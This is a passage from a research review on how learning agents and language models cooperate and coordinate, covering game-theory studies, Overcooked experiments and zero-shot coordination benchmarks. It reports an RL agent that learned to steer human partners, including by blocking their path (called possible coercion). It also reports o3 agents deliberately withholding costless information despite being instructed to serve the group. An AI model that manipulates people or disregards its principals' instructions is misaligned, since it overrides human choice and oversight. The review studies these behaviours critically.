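The consistency assumption is a more serious problem in social dilemmas. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that mutual defection is the only outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma that leaves neither player with regret. Calculating regret holds the partner's moves fixed, so defecting always seems as if it would have earned more. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out that a player whose average regret falls to zero must therefore end up defecting. Two people who play tit-for-tat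 and cooperate throughout would then count as irrational. The paper proposes another measure, which includes how the partner would react to a different move. By that measure, neither tit-for-tat player has a reason to defect before the last round.

### Learning from how people respond

Human data also records how people react to others, and an agent can use those reactions to learn how best to act. *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a simulation based on how children had behaved towards a robot. Two bandit algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB1, learned to cooperate with the simulated children about 95% and 93% of the time. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the cooperation of both algorithms had fallen to 40%, as people's had. The researchers in the child-robot study tuned both algorithms first, and the result depended on the payoffs and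 on how often the simulated children returned cooperation.

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar idea with people playing Overcooked. An offline learner trains only on recorded moves and rewards, which it uses to estimate what each action leads to. It lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. Because it values an action by what can follow, it can combine the beginning of one recorded game with the end of another.

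The recordings were of 20 games between people under the standard rules, and five in which one player secretly earned a small bonus for moving ingredients onto counters. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring. Soup counted double in one kitchen if the AI's human partner delivered it, and in the other if it was made only from tomatoes. The AI had learned from the recordings with the rewards recalculated for the new scoring, which its partners did not know about.

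Ten people took part in the test, which compared the offline learner with a clone of all the players, a clone of the best games, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained without human data. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, the offline learner averaged 220 points when the human had to deliver, about 50% more than the best alternative. With the tomato bonus, it averaged 165 points, about twice as many as the alternatives.

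In one game, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this in the recordings, though some players had put a plate down and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The agent had learned what people do when a plate is within reach and exploited this, which a clone is not trained to do.

In a second experiment, an agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It blocked the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. In this experiment's recordings, one player in each human pair knew about the tomato bonus, so the players had more reason to try such tactics. When Hong and colleagues replaced the human partner with a program that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same, so the agent's higher scores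 with people came from changing what those people did.

Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 Overcooked study, told Science News that blocking someone's path could count as coercion, and that people have no way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist who was not involved, wanted better documentation of what the recordings contained and how people's behaviour had changed. Hong and colleagues also warn that an agent with the wrong objective could influence people for the worse.

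An agent that learns from people's reactions will take advantage of any reaction that raises its score. In Overcooked, this raised a score that both players shared. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method would teach an agent to cooperate with the forgiving partner described earlier, but to exploit the partner who cooperates 86% of the time no matter what the agent does.

### Demonstrations that agents can outgrow

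If agents can also practise, they can discover where their demonstrators were wrong. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) presents IBMARL, a method for teams that keeps a cloned policy involved throughout training. One person cannot steer several robots at once, so the demonstrator controls one robot while the others act on their current cloned policies, then moves on to the next. The cloned policies learn from the new data after each round. Because the other robots are active during recording, the data includes how the demonstrator adjusts to them.

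When reinforcement learning begins, each robot has two policies, the frozen clone and a new one that learns from reward. Both propose an action at every step, so three robots have eight possible combinations of actions. Networks called critics estimate the future reward of each combination, and the team usually carries out the one with the highest estimate. One robot may therefore follow its clone while another follows its new policy.

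Training also pulls each new policy towards the clone, with a penalty proportional to

g · (distance between the two actions)², where g = 1 / (1 + exp((Q_new − Q_clone)/β))

Q_new is the critics' estimate of how well the team will do if every robot follows its new policy, Q_clone is the same estimate if every robot follows its clone, and β sets how sharply g reacts to the difference. When the clones' actions look much better, g is close to 1, and when the new policies' actions look much better, g is close to 0 and the pull disappears. Each robot therefore stays close to the demonstrations only where they still seem useful, whereas the anchor penalty in the Diplomacy agents had the same weight in every situation. After training, each robot needs only its new policy.

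Zhang, Mattson and Brown tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Navigation, three robots each reach a goal. In Buzzwire, two robots guide a ball through a narrow corridor. In Balance, three robots lift a package on a beam, and in Transport, three robots push a package to a goal. The table gives average scores, where higher (or less negative) is better.

| Policy | Navigation | Buzzwire | Balance | Transport |
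|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −17.9 | −71.2 | 0.37 | 37.2 |
| Clones | −48.7 | −137.5 | 0.29 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | −43.9 | −194.6 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Best other method with demonstrations | −19.6 | −85.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| IBMARL | −20.9 | −68.9 | 0.42 | 21.3 |

IBMARL did better than its clones on all four tasks and better than the demonstrator on Balance and, narrowly, on Buzzwire. On Balance and Transport, none of the other methods learned anything useful. Robots that move at random almost never lift a package together, so they have almost no successes to learn from. Clones that succeed even 29% of the time provide plenty of them. On Transport, the score fell to 15.3, about the level of the clones, when the critics could not choose for each robot separately.

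This is good evidence for the weak claim that demonstrations are a useful starting point, but most of it does not involve people. The demonstrators in these tests were programs, and the one for Navigation was an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a more informative reward. The only human demonstrations came from one of the researchers, who played 24 episodes of Buzzwire and reached the goal in 13. With those demonstrations, IBMARL scored −87.7, compared with −143.4 for the clones and −109.4 for the best other method.

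The team tasks also give agents no reason to put their own score ahead of the team's. Zhang, Mattson and Brown score a policy by the team's average reward, and the critics estimate each action's value to the whole team, so when an agent departs from the demonstrations, it is because the team seems likely to gain. In a social dilemma where each agent pursues its own score, the same mechanism could work against cooperation. If each agent's critic counted only that agent's points, with β = 0.1, the half point gained by defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma would cut the pull towards a cooperative clone to less than 1% of its full strength. The agent would keep cooperating only if its critic had learned that the partner would retaliate later.

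## Whether language models keep the cooperation found in human text

Language models are the largest test of premise 4, that human solutions survive further training. Base models learn from text that contains many examples of people returning favours and holding grudges. Post-training seldom rewards a model for how it treats other agents, so it could weaken whatever cooperative habits the model learned from that text.

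### Seven model families, before and after

To see what post-training changes, researchers have to compare a base model with its later versions. Liu and colleagues did this in *Coopshift*, released in October 2026, for seven families of openly available models. In each family, they compared the base model with a version trained on demonstrations (example answers to imitate) and a later version tuned with preferences or rewards. All 21 models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

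Each model played seven games with copies of itself, covering 84 combinations of group size and payoffs in total. A game lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting five times. The researchers told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should aim for the most points in the long run. The agents could see the last two rounds in one set of games and the last forty in the other.

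In six of the games, players choose between two actions, one of which counts as cooperating. These six include the public-goods game and a donation game (a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player can pay to benefit the others). The table gives averages over the seven families. The last three rows come from the games with forty visible rounds.

| Measure | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
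|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation when agents see forty rounds instead of two (six games, percentage points) | −1 | −8 | −11 |
| Public-goods contributions, each unit returning 0.8 to every player | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Public-goods contributions, each unit returning 0.4 to every player | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| Donations | 54% | 14% | 10% |

After post-training, a longer history reduced cooperation in all seven families. Among the base models it did so in only two.

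Selfishness alone would not explain the lower rates. In the public-goods game, a player's score in a round is

1 − a + αk

where a is 1 if the player contributes and 0 otherwise, k is the number of contributors, and α is what each contribution returns to every player. Contributing therefore costs 1 − α. In the setting with the weakest case for contributing, there are three players and α is 0.4. Each gets 1.2 if all contribute, while a lone free-rider gets 1.8. If the others then stop contributing for good, everyone gets 1. The free-rider has gained 0.6 once and loses 0.2 in every later round. With a 99% chance of continuing, a player can expect 99 more rounds, so the total loss is 19.8 points. A selfish player who looks ahead should contribute if the others would otherwise withdraw, although free-riding by everyone is an equilibrium too.

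### Did the cooperation come from human text?

The results for individual model families don't fit well with the explanation the averages suggest, that models learned to cooperate from human text and later training removed this tendency. The next table shows how often each model contributed in the public-goods game with forty visible rounds, averaged over the four values of α that Liu and colleagues tested.

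| Family | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Llama/Tülu | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| Qwen3/Nemotron | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% |

The whole drop in the average comes from three families whose base models contributed nearly every time. In three others, post-training raised contributions. Those near-perfect rates do not resemble human behaviour. People contribute about 38% of what they have, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The post-trained models' averages of 38% and 37% are closer to that figure than the base models' 58%, but this is largely a coincidence, since individual post-trained models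 range from 4% to 89%.

The three base models that nearly always contributed did so whatever the return. Mistral's base model contributed 48% or 49% of the time at every payoff and donated between 47% and 50% of the time, which is close to chance. A model whose choices don't change with the payoffs may not be cooperating in any meaningful sense.

The results for SmolLM2's base model are a further reason for doubt. It chose the cooperative action at least 99% of the time in five games, but claimed almost the minimum in the traveller's dilemma. There, two players each claim a sum. The lower claimant receives their claim plus a bonus, and the other receives the lower claim minus a penalty, so both do well only if both claim a lot. SmolLM2 would behave like this if it favoured the first option and the researchers listed cooperation first in the five games and the lowest claim first in this one.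 *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study whose method *Coopshift* partly reuses, numbered the options in a way that fits this explanation, with contributing as option 0 and the highest claim as option 3.

Two base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, did respond to the payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers at a cost. OLMo's base model volunteered 83% of the time when the cost was an eighth of the benefit and 30% when it was seven eighths. Qwen3's rate fell from 98% to 82%. Both models usually joined a shared project that succeeds only if enough others join. But they donated only about 1% or 2% of the time in the donation game, which is the closest of the games to the Prisoner's Dilemma because keeping one's points always earns more in the current round. Post-training therefore had almost no cooperation to remove in that game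 from the base models that seem to understand the games best.

The same doubt applies to the effect of history. A model that always chooses the same action, or chooses at random, cannot become less cooperative when it sees a longer record of the past. OLMo is better evidence that post-training changes how a model responds to history, because its base model responded to payoffs. With the longer record, the base model cooperated slightly more, while the version trained on demonstrations cooperated 13.5 points less. InternLM2 changed in the other direction. The longer record reduced its cooperation by 7.6 points before post-training and by 2.3 points after training on demonstrations.

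Most of the average change appears during training on demonstrations, which made the fall in cooperation with longer history 6.9 points larger. Training on preferences or rewards added another 2.8 points, which could be chance. Demonstrations are often human data, so it is harder to attribute the change to a departure from human data. *Coopshift* does not separate human demonstrations from synthetic ones. Both kinds usually show one assistant answering a request, so a model could learn a lot from them without learning how people keep cooperation going.

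Later training can also raise cooperation. Liu and colleagues followed the Qwen3/Nemotron family through seven stages. In five of the games, when the models could see forty past rounds, cooperation was 46% for the base model and 39% after training on human preferences. It rose to 53% after the next stage, which rewarded the model for following explicit instructions, and was 52% after the final training on mathematics and programming. With the trust game included, a longer history still reduced cooperation more in every later version than in the base model.

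### Giving each model the same past

When a model plays with copies of itself, replacing it with a later version also changes its partners and the history they create. A slightly less forgiving model can end up responding to a much worse history. To separate this effect from the change in the model itself, Liu and colleagues gave different models identical histories and asked each for a single decision.

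In one test, the records followed scripts, such as everyone cooperating or only the partners cooperating. The instructions described the decision either as the last one or as having a 99% chance of a further round. A selfish player would have a reason to contribute only if more rounds were likely. Yet contributions to the public good averaged 74% when the round was the last and 73% when another was likely. The prospect of more rounds did make agents take less from a common resource. Restraint rose by 6 points in base models, 14 in models trained on demonstrations and 25 in models trained on preferences or rewards. At least in that game, post-training seems to have made models more sensitive to the future.

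The other test compared each model's decisions with and without seeing real records from earlier public-goods games. When another round was likely, seeing the record reduced contributions by 16 points in the demonstration-trained models and 22 in those tuned with preferences or rewards. When it was the last round, the reductions were 16 and 12. Models in both groups responded to what had happened before, even when nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. The gap between the two groups changed when the round was the last, but that change could be due to chance.

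This second test did not include base models, so it cannot show whether post-training made models less forgiving of the same behaviour. Hiding the record also shortened the instructions, which might have affected the answers. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues controlled for length by replacing the visible history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history matters more than its length.

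A model whose cooperation declines in this way may still be behaving as people do. In public-goods experiments, people's contributions also fall over time, partly because many people are willing to contribute but give a little less than others do. Both papers cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which people cooperated most when they could see a moderate amount of history and less when they could see more. A post-trained model that contributes less after others fail to cooperate may be closer to people than a base model that contributes 99% of the time whatever others do.

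### Predicting people and playing like them

Base models can still contain a lot of knowledge about how people cooperate. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict people's choices in games, rather than how the models themselves play. They collected 10,050 decisions from people in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each model the record of the game up to each decision and measured the probability it assigned to each option.

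Across 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from the same developers, the base model predicted people's behaviour better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But this advantage depended on having earlier rounds to predict from. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model did better in 61 comparisons and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model did better in 82 and the post-trained model in 4. Post-trained models also predicted people better in games played only once.

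Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training trains models to predict behaviour that people approve of. These predictions work for a single decision in a simple game, but in a long interaction people also bluff and retaliate. A learner would need to copy these responses to practise conditional cooperation, so the finding supports premise 3 for base models and suggests that post-training obscures part of what they learned.

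Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the same tendency in a much wider range of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,000 people. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it is growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

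The loss is avoidable. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model that researchers had trained further on records of psychology experiments. This training made it better at predicting people, even in tasks it had not trained on. The effect of later training therefore depends on what it teaches. A developer who wants to preserve human patterns of behaviour can include them in post-training.

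A model can predict people's choices well without playing like a person, which may explain why base models do well in these tests but behave oddly in *Coopshift*. In a prediction test, a model continues a record of choices a person made. When copies of the model play each other, the record contains only their own choices, and they can all continue a pattern that appears early. Shapira and colleagues also measured correlation, which is high when a model predicts more cooperation in the situations where people cooperate more, even if it predicts far too much cooperation in all of them.

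*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares 100-round games played by five small open models with an earlier experiment on people. People cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Falcon and Gemma nearly always did. Unlike people, Llama and Phi cooperated more when their partners changed. Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing partners.

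Phi's 28% cooperation rate matches that of people with changing partners, but Phi had a fixed partner, and people with a fixed partner cooperated twice as often. An average can hide such a difference, as it did for the clones of the Prisoner's Dilemma players. The comparison is rough because Gao and Raffo told the models that they were human decision-makers, and their changing-partner games paired a model that remembered past rounds with one that did not. They also required a one-letter answer, which left no room for written reasoning, whereas the models in *Coopshift* had to give reasons before choosing.

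### Which developer made the model

Commercial models are larger than those in *Coopshift*, but their base versions are usually unavailable. Affonso therefore compared 25 finished models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, but this is only a rough comparison because the models usually played ten rounds and were told how many there would be.

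The company that developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. Anthropic's four largest models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. In games of coordination and competition, by contrast, the 25 models behaved similarly.

Affonso takes this as a sign that the differences in cooperation come from post-training. Developers train their base models on much of the same public text, which could explain why the models have similar strategic skills. If that text also determined how much the models cooperate, they should cooperate about equally. Developers differ most deliberately in post-training, for example in how they want an assistant to treat others.

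The argument is plausible but indirect, because Affonso tested no base models. In *Coopshift*, cooperation in the public-goods game ranged from 10% to 100% among base models from different developers, so differences between developers may not come from post-training. Developers also choose and filter their training text differently. Cooperation also changed between model generations, falling from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini and rising from 8% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. These changes fit Affonso's explanation, but a new generation often has a new base model as well, so they may not come from post-training either.

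The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen, mostly cheaper models such as GPT-5 Nano, played each other as well as scripted strategies. The nine most capable, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted strategies and played each combination once. These differences make the exact rates hard to compare, but they cannot explain the gap between the extremes. In the first round, before any opponent had acted, GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated.

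Claude Opus 4.6 was much less forgiving than its high average suggests. It cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. By the formula given earlier for two agents that look only at each other's last move, a pair with these habits would end up cooperating about 38% of the time:

0.045 / (1 − 0.928 + 0.045) ≈ 0.38

Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of its partner's defections and 84% of its partner's cooperative moves, which projects to a long-run cooperation rate of about 2%. This projection is rough because the response rates come from several games and from opponents that included relentless defectors. A model might be more forgiving of a partner with a good record. Still, a model that cooperates readily with a reliable partner can be poor at restoring cooperation after a mistake.

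The models differed even more in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time when it knew that no further round would follow. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, the last. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, so neither model matches them. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may have learned to cooperate for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have applied the reasoning that favours defection.

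The newest models in the study are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have released newer ones since. Cooperation has changed a lot from one generation of models to the next, so these figures are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Post-training increasingly rewards models for solving problems through long written reasoning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) reported that such models free-ride, based on a comparison of different models. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning training causes the free-riding.

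In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, showing them between 0 and 80 of the past rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation never dropped below 95%. The decline was often smaller when the same models answered without reasoning first.

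The content of agents' reasoning seems to affect whether they cooperate. Where cooperation lasted, the agents wrote more about the long term and less about risk and past defections. To test whether this was a cause, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public-goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which had not appeared in the training.

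The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final decision, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead. Either way, a modest amount of further training on text written by models, not people, was enough to reverse the decline.

Affonso's data includes two models with and without an extended reasoning mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 39% and 40% of the time either way, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without the mode and 26.5% with it. The mode made almost no difference, although the models could also write out some reasoning before choosing when it was off. Together with the Mistral result, this suggests that reasoning does not by itself turn a cooperative model into a free-rider. The goals a model has learned to reason towards probably matter more.

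### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the gain that an agent gets from defecting in a social dilemma. They gave ten copies of a model 20 rounds to complete tasks, each of which required four pieces of information that were spread among the agents. Any agent could ask for a piece, and its holder could send a copy without losing anything. Only the agent that completed a task earned money from it, but every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total.

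A simple program that requested everything it needed and sent everything it was asked for completed 204 tasks. Of the eight language models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 79% as many tasks as the program, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 65%. More capable models did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

An agent can fail at this task because it does not share information or because it is bad at asking for information and finishing its work. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to tell these causes apart.

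| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated, so agents must share | Sharing automated, so agents must ask and finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When o3 received every piece of information it requested, it came close to the best possible result, so it clearly understood the task. It failed at sharing information. The agents' private notes also showed deliberate decisions to withhold information, though such notes may be more rationalisation than explanation.

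The overall scores make the contrast between o3 and o3-mini look clearer than it is. When requests were automated, o3-mini did almost as badly as o3, but when copies of o3-mini made their own requests, they answered 95% of them. Perhaps the agents shared willingly in exchanges they had started themselves, and much less when software sent them large numbers of requests. The experiment therefore does not show that o3, the more capable model, is generally less willing to help.

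The study did not include base models, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the withholding. It does show that a model first trained on human text can refuse to help the group, even when it is plainly told to help and would lose nothing by helping. Yadav and colleagues found that a small payment for each truthful piece of information got the withholding models to share much more. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit at once mainly helped the models that had struggled with the task itself.

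## Do separately built AI agents coordinate because they share human knowledge?

Premise 5, that human solutions carry over to AI partners, is easiest to test in games where the partners want the same outcome. If two agents from different developers learned from similar human text, that could be enough for them to find the same solution without training together.

### Choices that stand out

People often manage to coordinate without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a game in which two people each name heads or tails, and both win if their answers match. Choosing at random works only half the time, as in the corridor, but people do much better because most say heads. Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out to people with a common background, and each person expects the other to notice them too.

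*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have focal points. It set 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number, for 16 models and 301 people. Some players only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match the answer of another player of the same kind. The table shows how often two players agreed.

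| Players | Any valid answer | Told to match |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |

The models looked for answers that stand out. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when any positive number would do, and 78.8% when they had to match. But they matched more often than people by about the same margin in both conditions (44 and 41 percentage points), so most of their lead comes from the models being alike, and little from better reasoning about the other player. Pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time even with no reason to match, and they also matched more often than people when they had to. This similarity can do harm where agents ought to choose differently.

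Different options may stand out to models and to people. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models the matching questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer depended more on culture and the models tended to choose whichever option was in the middle.

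The models improved to the human level or above when Aharon and colleagues asked them to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans. The models had apparently learned what stands out to people but did not use that knowledge unprompted. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, which the researchers had shuffled.

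### Coordinating without a common background

Researchers in zero-shot coordination have mostly tried to avoid relying on focal points. They assume that developers can agree in advance on a general training method, but not on how to play any particular game. The method then has to produce compatible policies across separate training runs.

Other-Play, the method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced along with the lever game, does this by making arbitrary choices useless. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1 point can swap places, but the tenth, worth 0.9, cannot. During training, the method relabels the game at random for one of the two partners. The agent therefore learns the policy π with the highest

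average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ is a relabelling, φ(π) is the same policy after that relabelling, and J is the score of the pair. A policy that always pulls the third lever matches its relabelled copy one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. A policy that pulls the tenth lever always scores 0.9. Every training run therefore ends with the tenth lever, and separately trained agents match.

Other-Play only works if the designer knows the game's symmetries, which are hard to identify when the game is complicated. It also doesn't help agents choose between two equally good conventions when no relabelling turns one into the other.

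Off-Belief Learning limits what an agent may infer from its partner's actions, as a game called Cat & Dog illustrates. A sender sees either a cat or a dog, and a guesser behind a wall tries to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The sender can switch on a lamp on the guesser's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. The sender can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which gains them 1 point. If the guesser declines to guess, the pair gains half a point.

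If the partners had agreed that a lit lamp means "cat", they would score 10 every time. The opposite code would work just as well, so strangers cannot know which to use. Off-Belief Learning solves the problem in these steps:

1. It starts from a reference policy that acts at random.
2. The guesser interprets the lamp as if the sender had followed that policy. A random sender lights the lamp equally often for cats and dogs, so the lamp carries no information.
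3. The guesser works out the best reply to this belief. A guess is worth 0 on average, so declining, at half a point, is better.
4. The sender expects this reply. Using the lamp would earn half a point, ending the game 1 point, and removing the wall 10 − 5 = 5 points. The sender removes the wall.

The result can then serve as the reference policy for a second level of training, and so on. In Hanabi, a first-level player takes a hint only as a literal fact about the cards, so a hint is useful when it tells the partner enough to play a card. A second-level player can infer that a hinted card is probably playable. Conventions therefore develop from the rules of the game instead of from chance events in training.

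Off-Belief Learning requires a simulator that can replay situations with imagined past actions, and each level requires more training. Developers also have to choose the same reference policy. Because an agent interprets past actions as if that policy had produced them, it ignores any convention that it and its partner establish during the game.

### When each model finds a different signal natural

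In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use human associations to coordinate in nine small games. In one game, Cat & Dog, a lit lamp might suggest one animal more than the other to a person. Text agents read the situation and chose one move at a time, while code agents wrote a complete program for both players in a single attempt. The researchers told both kinds of agent to aim for a high score with separately developed partners.

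Most of the agents did badly. In Cat & Dog, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but still chose "on means cat". OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as the guesser, wrote that the opposite code was natural. The table gives the average scores of programs written by five models in Cat & Dog and in two versions of Tiny Hanabi. In Tiny Hanabi, the first player, who holds one of two cards, can use their move to tell the second player which one.

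| Game | Safe score | Own copy | Another run of the same model | A different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | 5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equally good codes | 8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, one best code | 8 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

When Tiny Hanabi had two equally good codes, the models used alphabetical order as a focal point. They played A for card 1 and C for card 2, and strangers scored well above the 8 points from the safe option. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning cannot use alphabetical order, so they would choose the safe option. In the version with one best code, that code was the reverse, A for card 2 and C for card 1. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so strangers scored less than 8.

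In Cat & Dog, many programs also relied on order but disagreed about what it was. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", while others put "off" first because they treated it as zero. Hayler and colleagues note that alphabetical order would also depend on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. The models therefore had common associations from human text, but this did not determine which association each would use.

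The models were also poor at predicting themselves. When GPT-5.2 played the sender, it removed the wall about 75% of the time. After the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it lit the lamp whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the lamp to work out which animal was there.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option, while several much stronger ones did not. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never removed it at the lowest reasoning setting but removed it 74% of the time at the highest.

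Hayler and colleagues found that a short written rule helped more. It told agents to avoid any signal that they could replace with an equally good one. With it, all 16 pairings of four models, including pairings of models from different companies, scored exactly 5 in Cat & Dog. Worked examples from other games did not have this effect. Like Other-Play, the rule gives developers something to agree on in advance, but it is written in plain language.

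The rule can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, text agents could establish a code in the early rounds and use it afterwards. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 points out of a possible 100 without the rule, but 50 with it, because they gave up points for certainty in every round.

### Coding agents that work with strangers

Later in November 2026, Chirra and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, reported much better results. Their coding agents had two hours to write, run and revise a program, which then played the game without further help from the language model. The agents received the rules but no strategy, and had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. The researchers told the agents to aim for a high score with partners from independent runs, but the agents could test a program only with copies of itself. Each run received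 differently worded instructions, so two programs could not match merely because their prompts were identical.

Overcooked V2 was a demanding test because only one of the two cooks can see which dish to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a misunderstanding can push the total below zero. In two kitchens, the informed cook can show the recipe by starting the dish in a shared pot. In two others, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In the last two, the informed cook can only send signals with no fixed meaning, and the partner has to learn what they mean from the results.

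The first number is a program's score when paired with a copy of itself, and the second is its score when paired with a program from another run. The middle column gives the highest score between runs for any earlier method in the study.

| Kitchen | Standard self-play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
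| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
| Recipe button, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Recipe button, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Open signals, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Open signals, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

When Other-Play agents from different runs were paired, they scored no more than 62, and slightly below zero in three kitchens. The coding agents lost few points when they changed partners, except in some of the ring and wide kitchens.

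With the recipe button, a program needs no convention because the display means the same to everyone. With open signals, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs starts with a guess based on position and watches which ingredient the partner adds to the pot. It reuses signals that worked and tries another if the partner does nothing. The cook's half of the program treats a signal that changes after cooking has begun as a correction, and can set the unwanted dish aside. The first guess resembles a focal point, but the pair can recover if it is wrong, unlike the players in Cat & Dog.

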